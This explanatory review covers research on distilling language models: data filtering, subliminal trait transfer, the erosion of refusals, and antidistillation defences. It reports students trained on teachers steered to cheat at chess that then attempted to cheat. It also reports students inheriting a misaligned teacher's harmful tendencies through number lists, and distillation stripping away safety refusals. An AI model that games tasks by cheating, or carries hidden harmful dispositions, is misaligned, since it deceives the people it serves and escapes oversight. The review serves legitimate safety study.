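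Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A news story about farming may contain one sentence on infectious disease, so dropping the whole story wastes useful text, while keeping it teaches the model some medicine. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model read those tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the more effective version, a blank marker replaced them.

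An unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computing than the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally badly, and about 30 times less than the largest document-filtered model. Both factors grew with model size. After further training, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, except for a slight loss in biology with token filtering. In free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were at least ten times less correct, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

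Medical exams depend heavily on facts, so these results are better evidence about factual knowledge than about reasoning. Even the largest models tested were small, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable one might learn a subject from the few examples the classifier misses. Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for the method.

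Pretraining filters are also of little use to the owner of a closed teacher, because only the student's developer can apply them, and a developer that wants the dangerous ability has no reason to do so. The filters can help when distillers use an open-weight student whose pretraining data was already filtered to remove the subject.

### Could synthetic data restore what was removed?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text it takes to undo filtering. Their largest model had about 1 billion weights and was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens. After document filtering, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers lowered its loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level. After token filtering, this took 230,000 tokens. For comparison, Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained about 10 million tokens.

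Glarou and Jaggi also tried actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times that of document filtering alone, with little effect on the model's general loss. The advantage was only about threefold in their smallest model, so it seems to grow with model size.

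These figures are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and layout, without learning enough to answer hard questions. The unfiltered model in the comparison had not been fine-tuned on those papers, which made its loss easier to match. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues removed. Together the results suggest that a filtered model quickly relearns the surface features of a subject but takes longer to regain exact knowledge.

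Whether a filtered model gains the missing knowledge later depends heavily on the content of the later data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on general Wikipedia text, the models did not acquire the biology they had never learned. The same training quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining, because the knowledge was still in that model's weights.

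Researchers trained models on documents that a teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had rewritten to contain false biology. They hoped this would make the models more resistant, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test. A higher score after training on synthetic data therefore doesn't prove that a model has regained the missing knowledge.

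None of these experiments trained a filtered student on a much stronger teacher's permitted answers, which is the case that matters most here. Those answers would probably improve the student's reasoning and teach it whatever facts they contained, including dual-use facts that the teacher's classifier allows. The student would probably still lack any other missing facts unless it could look them up.

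### What happens to the refusals

An output filter protects the teacher's customers and the public only from answers the teacher writes. The filter is a separate classifier running on the company's computers, so a student can't acquire it by training on text. The student could learn to refuse by training on the teacher's refusals, but a developer collecting useful solutions has good reason to discard them. Anthropic warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures, as does *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

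Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small open-weight models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using the teachers' token probabilities as well as reference answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama student's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40%. On another set, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16% to 51%.

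The damage was uneven. On a third set, the Llama student's rate rose only from 3% to 5%. The damage was usually smaller when the training text left out the markers that show who is speaking in a chat. Still, no one had put anything harmful in the data, so a filter for harmful content would have removed nothing.

Even training on safe answers may not make student models safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. The suggested causes include that fine-tuning tends to erode safety training in general and that distillation amplified the teacher's occasional lapses.

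A developer can train refusals back into a student model, even if the student knows nothing about the subject. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. But the model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

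Harmful tendencies seem harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions from a model's synthetic agent data didn't remove the disposition behind them.

The table compares what a student could gain under each filter. The entries for an unlearned teacher assume a student that has not been pretrained, since a pretrained student keeps its own knowledge.

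| | Refusals and classifiers on the teacher's answers | Unlearning in the teacher, then a fresh student | Filtering the student's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | Remove nearly all that the rules forbid | Removes most of those on the suppressed subject | Removes most, but the student can use any that appear in its prompt |
| Facts | Remove some, but leave dual-use facts and all that the student already knows | Removes most of those on the suppressed subject | Removes many, but later training on the subject can restore them |
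| General skill | Leave nearly all of it | Leaves most of it | Leaves nearly all of it |
| The teacher's refusals | Don't pass to the student unless its developer trains on them | Not tested | Has no effect on them, though the developer can train the student to refuse |

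## Can traits pass through answers that never mention them?

A student model can pick up an unwanted trait from its teacher, such as a bias, a favourite phrase or a habit of cheating on tests, even if the student's developer deletes every answer that mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

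### A preference passed through numbers

Cloud and colleagues first gave the teacher a preference. The simplest way to do this is with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, such as "You love owls." They then asked the teacher many times to continue a short list of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining prompts and answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

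The GPT-4.1 students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. This control is needed because fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift a model's answers to such open questions, according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*.

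The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, list reasoning traces as another kind of text that has produced it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on an animal-loving teacher's solutions to GSM8K problems, and the students came to prefer similar animals. A correct solution from such a teacher could pass every filter discussed so far.

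In another version, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies. They removed any numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful answers.

The effect is fragile. GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code. Students also pick up related traits. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, one student model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald gained more preference for green than for emerald. They ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised each one's probability, and the teacher's trait came first in only 25% of 900 cases. That is still far above the 3% expected by chance, but a developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could miss much of what the student learned.

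### Recognizing digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed that an ability can pass this way, using small networks that recognize handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random starts. Each network has ten outputs that score the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns from 50,000 labelled images, and its training ignores the extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

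When Kitkana and Arora tested them on real digits, the students got 55% right on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would score about 10%. The students had not been trained on any digits, whereas Hinton and colleagues' small network, which recognized 3s without having been trained on one, had been trained on the other digits.

This happens because the network computes all 13 outputs from the same hidden layers. Learning the digits changed those layers in the teacher, which also changed the extra outputs. To match them, the student had to change its own hidden layers, and because it had started from the same weights, its changes partly resembled the teacher's. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that the experiment strictly requires shared starting weights. Noise also works better than real images, which they attribute to noise exercising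 more of the hidden layers.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealized version of this process. The core of the theorem follows from the linear approximation that Li, Ying and colleagues use.

Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, which mathematicians call the Jacobian. The student hasn't trained yet, so the gap between the teacher's outputs and its own is approximately

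gap ≈ J Δ_T.

The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared gap. The step carries each output's error back to the weights that affect it, which amounts to multiplying by Jᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. With a learning rate η, the student's weights change by

Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ × gap ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T.

To compare the two directions, multiply the teacher's and student's changes weight by weight and add up the products. This sum is called the inner product:

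Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η Δ_Tᵀ JᵀJ Δ_T = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, which the teacher's training raised by 3 and 1. On an unrelated prompt, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the gap between the teacher's output and the student's is 3 − 1 = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.2 and −0.2. The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the inner product of the student's and teacher's weight changes is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Because this is positive, the student has moved towards the teacher overall.

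If the teacher's change was a gradient descent step on some loss, with learning rate ε, the student's step changes the same loss by about −(Δ_T · Δ_S)/ε. This quantity can't be positive, so the student tends to improve at whatever the teacher was learning. The prompt's content affects the result only through J, which is why the inputs can be noise or lists of numbers.

The theorem doesn't determine how much the student gains, and the gain can be zero. In the example, if the output fell by 3 for each unit of the second weight, the gap would be 3 − 3 = 0 and the student would learn nothing. The argument also depends on both models starting with the same weights. Otherwise, the gap would include every other difference between them, and a step that reduced it might not resemble the teacher's training.

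It also covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora therefore studied a full training run by comparing each of the student's steps with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average agreement of only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But when they removed the part of every step that lay along that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This small overlap evidently gave the student its ability, at least in this network.

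The theorem also does not directly cover the best-known experiment, where a system prompt makes the teacher love owls. That teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ_T is zero. The argument applies only if we treat the prompt as a small change to the model, which one of the proposed mechanisms roughly does.

### What in the numbers carries the preference?

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of another. A language model computes its token probabilities from an internal list of a few thousand numbers, which is too few to represent each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may therefore also raise that of "087". A teacher model with a preference for owls would then write "087" slightly more often,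 and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

Telling a Qwen model that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher was prevented from writing any token to which it gave a probability below 5%. The rate at which students acquired the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, so low-probability tokens seem to carry only part of the signal.

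According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persists even without entangled tokens in the training data. Schrodi's group attributes it to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. For example, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might write the same first four numbers in a list but a different fifth. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that when training skipped these positions, the group's students no longer acquired the trait.

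The features of the data that carry a trait may vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced all the numbers in a teacher's lists with random draws that matched how often the teacher began a list with each number, which removed any pattern in their order. In small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so number frequencies carried much of the preference. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers sharply reduced the effect.

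### The steering-vector account

These proposals concern where the signal is, while Blank and colleagues (June 2026) tried to explain what changes inside the student. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate values called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as talking about cats.

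Blank and colleagues ran the teacher with and without its system prompt and averaged the difference in its activations, which gave them a vector for the teacher. Comparing the student before and after fine-tuning gave them a vector for the student. The two pointed in similar directions. They then tested whether the vectors caused the effect:

- Students acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers, even though its system prompt remained.
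- Students did acquire preferences when the teacher had the vector and no system prompt.
- Adding the student's vector to an untrained model significantly raised its preference for the animal.
- Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

On this account, the system prompt works much like adding a vector, and the student learns to imitate the addition. The vector makes the model like cats, and it also has arbitrary effects on which numbers the model writes. A filter removes signs of the liking for cats, but the student can still learn the whole vector from its effects on the numbers.

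The account also gives a reason why some traits don't pass. Blank and colleagues measured how strongly the teacher vectors for 16 animals could each steer an untrained Qwen model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't acquire preferences for those animals. A student trained on the output of a model with a random vector still learned that vector, but it didn't correspond to any recognizable trait.

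Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector explains the whole effect. Adding the student's vector to the untrained Qwen model did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it from the student did not fully eliminate the preference. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the data than after two. Their account doesn't explain the digit experiment.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

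Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each table of weights. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change the table. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also from June 2026, reports that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

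The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, but with the default prompt for Qwen, the model it was built on, it did so in fewer than 1%. A brief test using only the default prompt would have suggested that the preference had not transferred.

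The two June papers both found the effect under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning, and both found that a single direction accounts for most of it. Blank and colleagues identified this direction in the activations. In the LoRA study, the main direction of the trained correction was enough to recover most of the effect at ranks below 64.

Further experiments contradicted their shared negative result. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, because the best rate depends on the rank, and the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared. With 25,800 number sequences, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2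 LoRA. Tang and colleagues also got the effect with full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million weights.

The effect is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, but LoRA does make it much stronger. So do other constraints on training, such as penalizing large changes to the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple solutions, and that a student model that reproduces the teacher's numbers in a simple way shows the teacher's preference more strongly. LoRA's influence matters in practice because developers often use it. A larger data set does not protect against the effect, since adding new examples strengthened it more than repeating old ones.

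### Why related models matter

A rival developer usually fine-tunes a base model unrelated to the teacher, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The steering-vector account also gives reason to doubt that traits would transfer in this case. Two models may both represent owls, but their accidental links between owls and numbers differ, so numbers linked to owls in one model may be linked to nothing in the other. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network, which the student must share to trace a shift in the numbers back to the bias that caused it. Blank and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they used steering vectors from OLMo to try to help it predict Qwen's numbers. The vectors made OLMo's predictions worse.

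Tang and colleagues measured how much the relationship matters by training many students on number lists under different settings. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The gains below are in percentage points of probability, relative to a matched control:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
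|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, contrary to what the first results suggested, but the effect is usually small. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

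Other work in 2026 found that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

### Finding a trait that no answer mentions

The data can identify a teacher's trait even when nobody can see it there. Hu and colleagues show that if a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, no other prompt predicts the teacher's answers as well on average. Their method searches for the system prompt under which the untrained model best predicts the data. It produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It sometimes worked even when a student trained on the data had not acquired the trait.

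This method gives developers a better check than searching for forbidden words, but it requires access to the inner workings of the model that wrote the data. A company could run it on data from its own models, but a customer of a closed model would have to test the student's behaviour instead.

### Can complex abilities pass this way?

The networks in the digit experiment were tiny, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested language models. The researchers first trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student built on the same model and trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. It reached 59.8% in a version that confined both models' training to their attention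 layers, which combine information from different tokens. The teacher in that version scored 95.2%, so the student closed 48% of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. A control student scored 26.6% after training on answers from the original model, which had not been trained to count letters.

The base model could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have elicited an existing ability. To test whether a new ability could transfer, Dubiński and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in pretraining data. A small random network turns four whole numbers into four others, and the language model has to predict its output. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. The student then trained on about 260,000 of the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation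 in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Another student, trained only on the text, explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers. A customer who receives only text from a closed model could train a student only in the second way.

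These results also complicate the steering-vector account, because the student had apparently learned something that one vector couldn't represent. A vector optimized directly for the number task matched the student on familiar inputs, explaining 39% of the variation. On inputs between those in the training data, the vector explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%.

Behavioral tendencies also passed from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, and students trained on its number sequences attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the text of its number sequences followed the rule for up to 17% of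 such prompts, but needed 4.5 million sequences.

All of these students shared a base model with their teacher. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the student a different base model from the teacher's in the letter-counting task, it scored 9.5%, no better than the 9.8% it had scored before training. The student model could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

There is strong evidence that narrow traits can pass between closely related models, and some evidence that skills can partly pass too. There is very little evidence that complex skills pass this way between unrelated models, though researchers have tested few such cases. When a rival distills a closed model into an unrelated one, most of the gain comes from the visible content of the answers, such as worked steps, methods and facts. Subliminal learning is a bigger problem for a company that trains new versions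 of a model on the output of older ones, because the versions may share a base model and the company can use the full token probabilities.

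## Can answers be altered so that they teach a student less?

Since a rival learns mainly from the visible content of a closed model's answers, the model's owner might change that content. Antidistillation means altering a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a student. The altered answers must still serve paying customers, so Ma and colleagues set two conditions: students trained on the altered answers should score much lower than students trained on the originals, and the teacher's own accuracy should hardly fall.

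Both conditions could hold because people and models use an answer differently. Someone reading the solution about Natalia's clips wants to follow the argument to 72 and will skim over a stray "Hmm", but a student model trains on every token. An alteration that a reader barely notices might therefore do real harm to a student's training.

### Changing the answer as the teacher writes it

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known method, which shifts the teacher's probabilities towards tokens that are still plausible under the teacher but would make a student trained on them perform worse.

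To find such tokens, the owner needs a student to test them on. It can't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a task that the owner wants to protect, such as predicting the solutions to a large set of mathematics problems. If the proxy took one training step on a token x, with learning rate η, its loss on that task would change by

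Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ),

where p(x; θ) is the probability that the proxy gives to x after the text so far, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. A positive Δ means that training on x makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then picks its next token with probabilities proportional to

exp[log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x)].

Here p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability for x, and τ is the temperature, with higher values making the choice more random. The number λ sets how much weight the harm to a student gets. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it both lowers the scores of tokens that help a student and raises the scores of tokens that harm one.

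Computed directly, this would be hopelessly slow. For every token it wrote, the teacher would have to try a training step on each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary and rerun the whole mathematics test after each one. The shortcut starts from the fact that, for a small learning rate, Δ(x)/η is approximately the inner product ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x; θ). An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of asking how a step towards x changes the proxy's loss, the owner can ask how a step that raises the loss changes the proxy's probability for x:

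Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε, with g = ∇ℓ(θ).

The owner computes g once and keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one nudged by a tiny amount ε in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. At each position, the owner runs each copy once to score every token in the vocabulary. A token gets a higher score if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does.

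Suppose the teacher is completing "48 / 2 =" at temperature 1. It gives "24" a probability of 0.98 and "26" a probability of 0.02, and the scores Δ̂ are −1 for "24" and +1 for "26". The teacher writes "26" 2% of the time when λ is 0, 13% when λ is 1, and 53% when λ is 2. The student learns bad arithmetic, but the customer also gets a wrong answer. Now suppose the teacher is choosing between two equally good ways to begin a sentence, each with a probability of 0.5, and the scores are again −1 and +1. With λ at 1, it picks the opening that is more harmful to the student 88% of the time, and the customer's answer is no worse. The method is attractive to the extent that it can harm the student through choices like this one.

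Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with three different models. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different family than the proxy. On both GSM8K and MATH, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. The researchers also compared the method with raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil traces. Pushing the student below its score before this training meant raising the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, while with antidistillation sampling the teacher could still score 70%.

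### What readers lose

A customer would compare a teacher at 70% with the unaltered teacher, not with a worse one at 20%. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on GSM8K with the same teacher and student. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's performance by 37.88% and the teacher's accuracy by 19.03%. DOGe, a rival method that retrains the teacher's last layer to mislead a proxy student, preserved the teacher's ability but lowered the student's performance by only 4.38%.

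Altering answers can make them harder to follow as well as less accurate. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling could make a model switch languages in the middle of an English problem or leave meaningless fragments in its working, sometimes while still reaching the right final answer. They call this anti-distillation hacking, because a method can do well on a test of final answers while making the explanation unreadable. A customer who wants only the final answer may not mind, but one who wants to check the steps can't use the trace to do so.

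Hartman and Choraria (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that degraded traces are statistically distinguishable from normal ones, so a distiller can discard them or ask again. Their method removes sentences that strongly influence a model's output but whose content the trace repeats elsewhere. The edited traces stay legible, but students with 1 to 3 billion weights learned less from them.

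A distiller can also adapt its training to the defense. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that, at one setting of λ that left the teacher with 81.56% accuracy, an adaptive student scored 11.92 points higher than a student trained on the altered traces in the ordinary way. Filtering out visibly damaged traces was much less effective. In two comparisons on GSM8K, the adaptive student beat students trained on filtered traces by 12.69 and 15.73 points. *The Distillation Game* argues for judging these defenses on how good the traces are for human readers and how much computation they take to generate, as well as on the two accuracies. Antidistillation sampling also does badly on computation, since the provider has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token.

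### Rewriting the finished answer

Several later methods alter the text only after the teacher has finished writing, so the final answer is not affected. Ma and colleagues (February 2026) instruct a second language model to rewrite the finished trace so that it keeps its meaning but works badly as training data. To find a good instruction, they have another model propose candidates. They train several proxy students on the text each candidate produces, score the candidate by how much accuracy those students lose, and feed the scores back to the proposing model. They also tried optimizing the text mathematically against a proxy, but the resulting changes may hurt only that proxy.

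The rewriting reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because capable students are better at learning reasoning, whether it is sound or corrupted.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, took more care to keep the traces readable. Their method first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words tell a reader little, but they have a large effect on a student's training because the student assigns them low probability. The method then moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. For Natalia's clips, the altered trace might begin by stating that she sold 24 in May and then explain that 24 is half of 48. People are used to this order in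 mathematics, where a lemma comes before its proof. But a student that learns to write "24" first has to produce the number before it has done the division.

A small model with 1.5 billion weights can make both changes, for about 4% more computing than the teacher uses alone. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned students on two public collections of traces, in the original and the altered form. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems:

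| Student | Training examples | Original traces | Altered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Training on more altered traces did little to make up for the alteration. The 7-billion-weight mathematics model learned less from 114,000 altered traces than from 17,000 originals. Using a bigger student did compensate, as the largest one scored higher on altered traces than the 14-billion-weight one did on originals. The largest student was also among the least affected, which doesn't fit the pattern Ma and colleagues saw in their much smaller models.

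These losses are small compared with what the students probably gained. On AIME 2024, Ding and colleagues' largest student scored 54.2% after training on original traces and 46.9% after training on altered ones. Muennighoff and colleagues started with a chat version of the same model, which scored 26.7% before training on any traces. If Ding and colleagues' student started at about the same level, the altered traces still produced roughly three quarters of the improvement that the original traces did.

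Readers seem to have lost very little, since most people judged the altered traces about as informative as the originals in 31 questionnaires. But they weren't asked to find an error in a trace, and a "Wait" where the model doubted itself could help with that.

Li, Pan and colleagues' own method addresses the complaints about garbled text. A small model reduces the finished trace to a list of its main steps and how they depend on each other. A program then merges neighbouring steps at random, up to a maximum size. The teacher turns the result back into prose and attaches its original final answer. The prose is grammatical and the answer is as accurate as before. Li, Pan and colleagues report that students learn less from these rewritten traces than from the output of antidistillation sampling or DOGe.

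The method draws on cognitive load theory, which holds that unclear presentation uses up attention a learner needs for the subject itself. Educators use the theory to make lessons easier, whereas this method uses it to make the teacher model's answers harder to learn from. The instructions for the final step tell the teacher model to use dense, formal, less transparent language and to suppress intermediate details. Because the theory describes human learners, a trace written this way should burden human readers too. The method repairs the grammar, but that seems unlikely to help a reader who wants to follow the working.

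| Method | Student's loss | Cost to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 37.88% on GSM8K, in Li, Pan and colleagues' test | Accuracy down 19.03%; some garbled or mixed-language working |
| DOGe | 4.38% in the same test | Accuracy kept; text sometimes unnatural, according to Ma and colleagues |
| Trace rewriting | Up to 61.3% | Accuracy kept or improved |
| Information-preserving reformulation | 6 to 12 points, averaged over four tests | Most readers judged it about as informative as the original |
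| Answer-then-Edit | More than with antidistillation sampling or DOGe | Accuracy kept; details suppressed and wording denser |

The students' losses come from different models and tests, so the table can't rank the methods.

Those losses also generally depend on the distiller training on the text as received, but a distiller could first have another model clean it up. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which alters the style of the traces, reports that an older paraphrasing program failed to restore a student's performance on GSM8K. That is encouraging for the defense, but a program that swaps words and reorders sentences is a weak test by current standards.

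### Why customers see summaries

Most closed services use a blunter defense, showing summaries instead of reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that anyone who extracts the hidden reasoning may learn things withheld from the final answer, and can use the reasoning to help reproduce the model's abilities. A summary still lets customers see roughly how the model reached its answer. Summaries can also stop a model from revealing passwords and access keys it has memorized, according to Javaheri and colleagues.

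Summarizing traces also deprives customers of much of the information in them. Ding and colleagues split original traces into pieces and searched the altered versions for a close match to each piece. They found matches for 91% of the pieces in their own reformulated traces, but for only 18% in summaries. In questionnaires, people clearly preferred the reformulated traces for the information they contained.

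### After reinforcement learning

Nearly all tests of these defenses measure the student as soon as it has finished imitating the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues (September 2026) argue that a serious rival would train the student further, so they retested two defenses after reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a teacher of 1.5 billion weights and a student of 0.5 billion. Low, mild and high settings of the defense reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three settings hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students trained on low and mild poisoning scored almost the same as the student trained on clean traces. Only the high setting did lasting damage, and at that setting the teacher was simply a poor model to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would probably be too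 much for a company to accept in a product.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even clean traces helped the student only slightly. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, it scored 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when it trained on clean traces first. Even a perfect defense could therefore have lowered its score by only 1.3 points on average. Clean traces helped more on one of the harder sets, raising the score from 36.9% to 40.2%, but students trained on mildly poisoned traces caught up with the clean-trained student there too.

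The test of summaries had more room to show a difference, because its student, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 6.2 points on average from distilling full traces before reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues replaced the full traces with reasoning they had rebuilt from summaries and final answers. The rebuilt reasoning had to be about as useful for training as the hidden original, but didn't have to match it. Right after distillation, the student trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the two harder sets of problems, although training on rebuilt reasoning sometimes made students lose more of their earlier ability on GSM8K.

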